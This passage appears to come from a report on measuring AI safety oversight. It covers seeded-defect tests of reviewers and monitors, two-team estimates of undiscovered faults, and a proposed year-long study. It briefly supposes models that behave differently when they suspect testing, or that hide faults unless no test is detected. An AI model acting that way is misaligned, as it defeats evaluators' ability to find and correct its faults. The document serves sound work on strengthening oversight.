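Every project helps test both features. With 24 projects, the company could compare the 12 that had daily contact with the 12 that did not, then compare the same 24 by who decided the reviewer's pay.

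Random assignment requires people to follow the lottery. A project head who dislikes the assigned reviewer may quietly consult a friend on another safety team, or a senior manager may reserve the best reviewers for an urgent launch. The researcher should still compare projects by the arrangement they were assigned, because projects that depart from it are probably unusual. The company should also spread skilled reviewers evenly across the arrangements, since a lottery among 24 projects could easily give one arrangement most of the best reviewers.

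### Seeded defects and backchecks

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch faults by planting a known number. If it plants 50 and reviewers find 30, their catch rate for those faults is 60%. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray displays, and medical laboratories have to process samples whose results the testers already know.

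AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors with planted failures. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, inserted failures of varying severity into records of AI agents' actions and measured how many the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI missed. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

This design works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Catching an obvious backdoor in code is weak evidence that reviewers would notice a model becoming slightly more sycophantic. Reviewers and AI models may also behave differently if they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much they normally catch. A small group outside the review team would have to keep a list of the planted faults and remove every one before release.

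Testing reviewers with seeded defects takes far less time than counting incidents. In the invented example from the theory of review, the embedded team spotted 30% of the defects that developers had missed and the independent team spotted 60%. About 40 seeded defects for each arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference, if catching one defect didn't affect the chance of catching another.

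A company could also copy the backchecks from Gujarat and have a second team repeat a random fifth of its safety tests. This should work better for models than for chimneys, because the company can save an exact copy of the model, while a factory's pollution may change from one day to the next. The second team must have no reason to protect the first. It also has to repeat each test several times, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Agreement between the teams would show only that the first reported its results accurately, since both could be running the wrong test.

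### Two teams reviewing the same model

Two teams that review the same model separately can help to estimate how many faults neither of them found. Suppose one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 faults, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the faults in the model, its 30 findings imply a total of 100. The general formula is:

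Estimated total = first team's faults × second team's faults ÷ shared faults = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, so an estimated 42 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 shared faults, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130 faults in total. It also depends on how strictly a reader judges whether two reports describe the same fault. Matching only 10 faults would raise the estimate to 120, while matching 15 would lower it to 80.

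The method assumes that one team finding a fault does not change the chance that the other team finds it. Shared blind spots break this assumption. If the model had another 50 faults that appeared only when it detected no sign of testing, neither team would find them. The teams would still find 40 and 30 faults, with 12 in common, and the formula would still give a total of 100. The true total would be 150, so 92 faults would remain undiscovered rather than the estimated 42.

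The estimate can be too low even if both teams have some chance of finding every fault. Suppose a model has 50 easy faults, which each team finds 60% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each team would find 30 easy faults and 10 hard ones. Both teams would find the same 18 easy faults and 2 hard ones, so the formula gives 40 × 40 ÷ 20 = 80 when the true total is 100. The overlap is larger than it would be if all faults were equally easy to find, because both teams find mostly the easy ones.

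If the teams divide the work, with one concentrating on hacking and the other on biology, few of their findings will overlap and the estimate will be too high. The company should therefore give both teams the same scope, time and access, and keep their notes apart until both have finished. Using teams with different training and tools would reduce their shared blind spots, but a low estimate would still be weak evidence that a model is safe.

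### Records that change with the structure

Better teams may record more errors. Amy Edmondson, in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), compared medication errors in eight hospital units with surveys of how well the nursing teams worked. She expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and relationships had higher recorded rates. Another researcher, who did not know the error rates, then studied the units and found that staff discussed mistakes more openly where the rates were higher. Edmondson thought these units recorded more errors because their staff were more willing to report them.

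An AI company could plant known defects in its models to help correct for differences in how well its oversight teams detect faults. Suppose one team logs 12 real faults and catches 40% of the planted defects, while another logs 20 and catches 80%. If the real faults are about as easy to find as the planted ones, the first team's model had about 30 faults and the second team's had about 25. Judged by the logs alone, the second model would look much worse.

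People also change what they record once managers start using the figures. Reviewers whose bonuses depend on the number of findings can split one fault into three tickets, and reviewers under pressure to be quick can close a ticket and open a new one. Charnock and colleagues mention a similar danger for whole companies, which may examine themselves less closely if they have to publish what they find. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing their definitions in advance, taking dates from the software instead of from staff, and keeping individual results away from the people who set pay.

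### AI agents in development and review

Organisation charts list people, but AI agents now do much of the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude models were writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Each week, automated monitors at Anthropic flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work, and people read about 50 of them.

If AI monitors catch most defects, they could hide the effect of how a company organises its people. Suppose monitors catch 80% of seeded defects under every arrangement, and human reviewers catch 30% of the rest under one arrangement and 60% under another. Then 14% of defects escape under the first and 8% under the second. Detecting this difference would take about 420 seeded defects for each arrangement, compared with 40 if the same reviewers worked without monitors. A study should therefore record whether a monitor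 or a person caught each defect, and include seeded defects of kinds that monitors are known to miss.

The choice of reviewing model also matters. Two teams that use the same model to look for faults will probably both miss the faults it misses, so the two-team estimate will be too low. And if the company upgrades its AI reviewers halfway through the year, comparing the months before and after a reorganisation will mix the effects of the two changes. A randomised comparison avoids this second problem as long as every project gets the upgrade at the same time.

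### A study that a company could run in a year

A company could run the study on 24 projects of similar size, such as product updates, new tools for AI agents and changes to safeguards. It would group them into six sets of four similar projects and, within each set, randomly assign one project to each of the four combinations of contact and pay. Reviewers would have the same hours, computing power, AI monitors and blocking authority in every project, so the study would not test whether blocking authority helps.

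The first two months would go on preparation, the next seven on development, review and release, and the last three on tracking repairs. An outside group would hold the list of seeded defects and publish its plan for the analysis before seeing any results. The company would measure:

- **Faults caught.** The outside group plants four defects in each project before developers do their own checks and eight afterwards. This measures developers and reviewers separately, and would reveal whether developers relax when they trust their reviewers.
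- **Waiting time.** The number of days from a request for review to a decision.
- **Total effort.** The engineer-days spent on the project, including repairs in the three months after release.
- **Response to findings.** The share of real findings that developers fix before release, and the number of objections that managers overrule.
- **Faults that everyone missed.** A second team separately reviews eight of the projects, two from each combination.
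- **Willingness to speak.** Developers and reviewers answer an anonymous survey at the start and end of the year.

The four rival expectations predict different results.

| Expectation | Seeded defects caught by reviewers | Waiting time | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close work is faster and safer | More with daily contact | Shorter with daily contact | Less with daily contact |
| Separation catches more but slows the work | More with separate reviewers | Longer with separate reviewers | More with separate reviewers |
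| Separation catches more and saves time overall | More with separate reviewers | Perhaps longer with separate reviewers | Less with separate reviewers |
| Leadership matters more than structure | Similar in all four combinations, but very different between project heads | Same pattern | Same pattern |

Reviewers might also do best when they have daily contact with developers but their pay is set separately, as the Navy's arrangement for Trident software suggests. If so, the company could keep its reviewers close to developers without letting project heads decide their bonuses.

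The study would have 192 seeded defects, or 96 on each side of a comparison. It could detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share reviewers catch, or about 23 points if results within each project are slightly correlated. Comparing one combination with another would leave 48 defects on each side, so the difference would have to be about 33 points to be detected.

A year may also be too short for the pay arrangement to have its full effect, since reviewers know the old system could return before their next promotion. A result for product updates may not apply to a company's most advanced models, whose releases carry higher stakes and are too rare for a lottery.

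The expectation that structure matters little would be the hardest to confirm. Even if reviewers caught the same share of defects under two arrangements, a true difference of up to about 16 percentage points in either direction would be within the margin of error. Three companies that ran the same study and pooled their 72 projects could reduce that margin to between nine and ten points.
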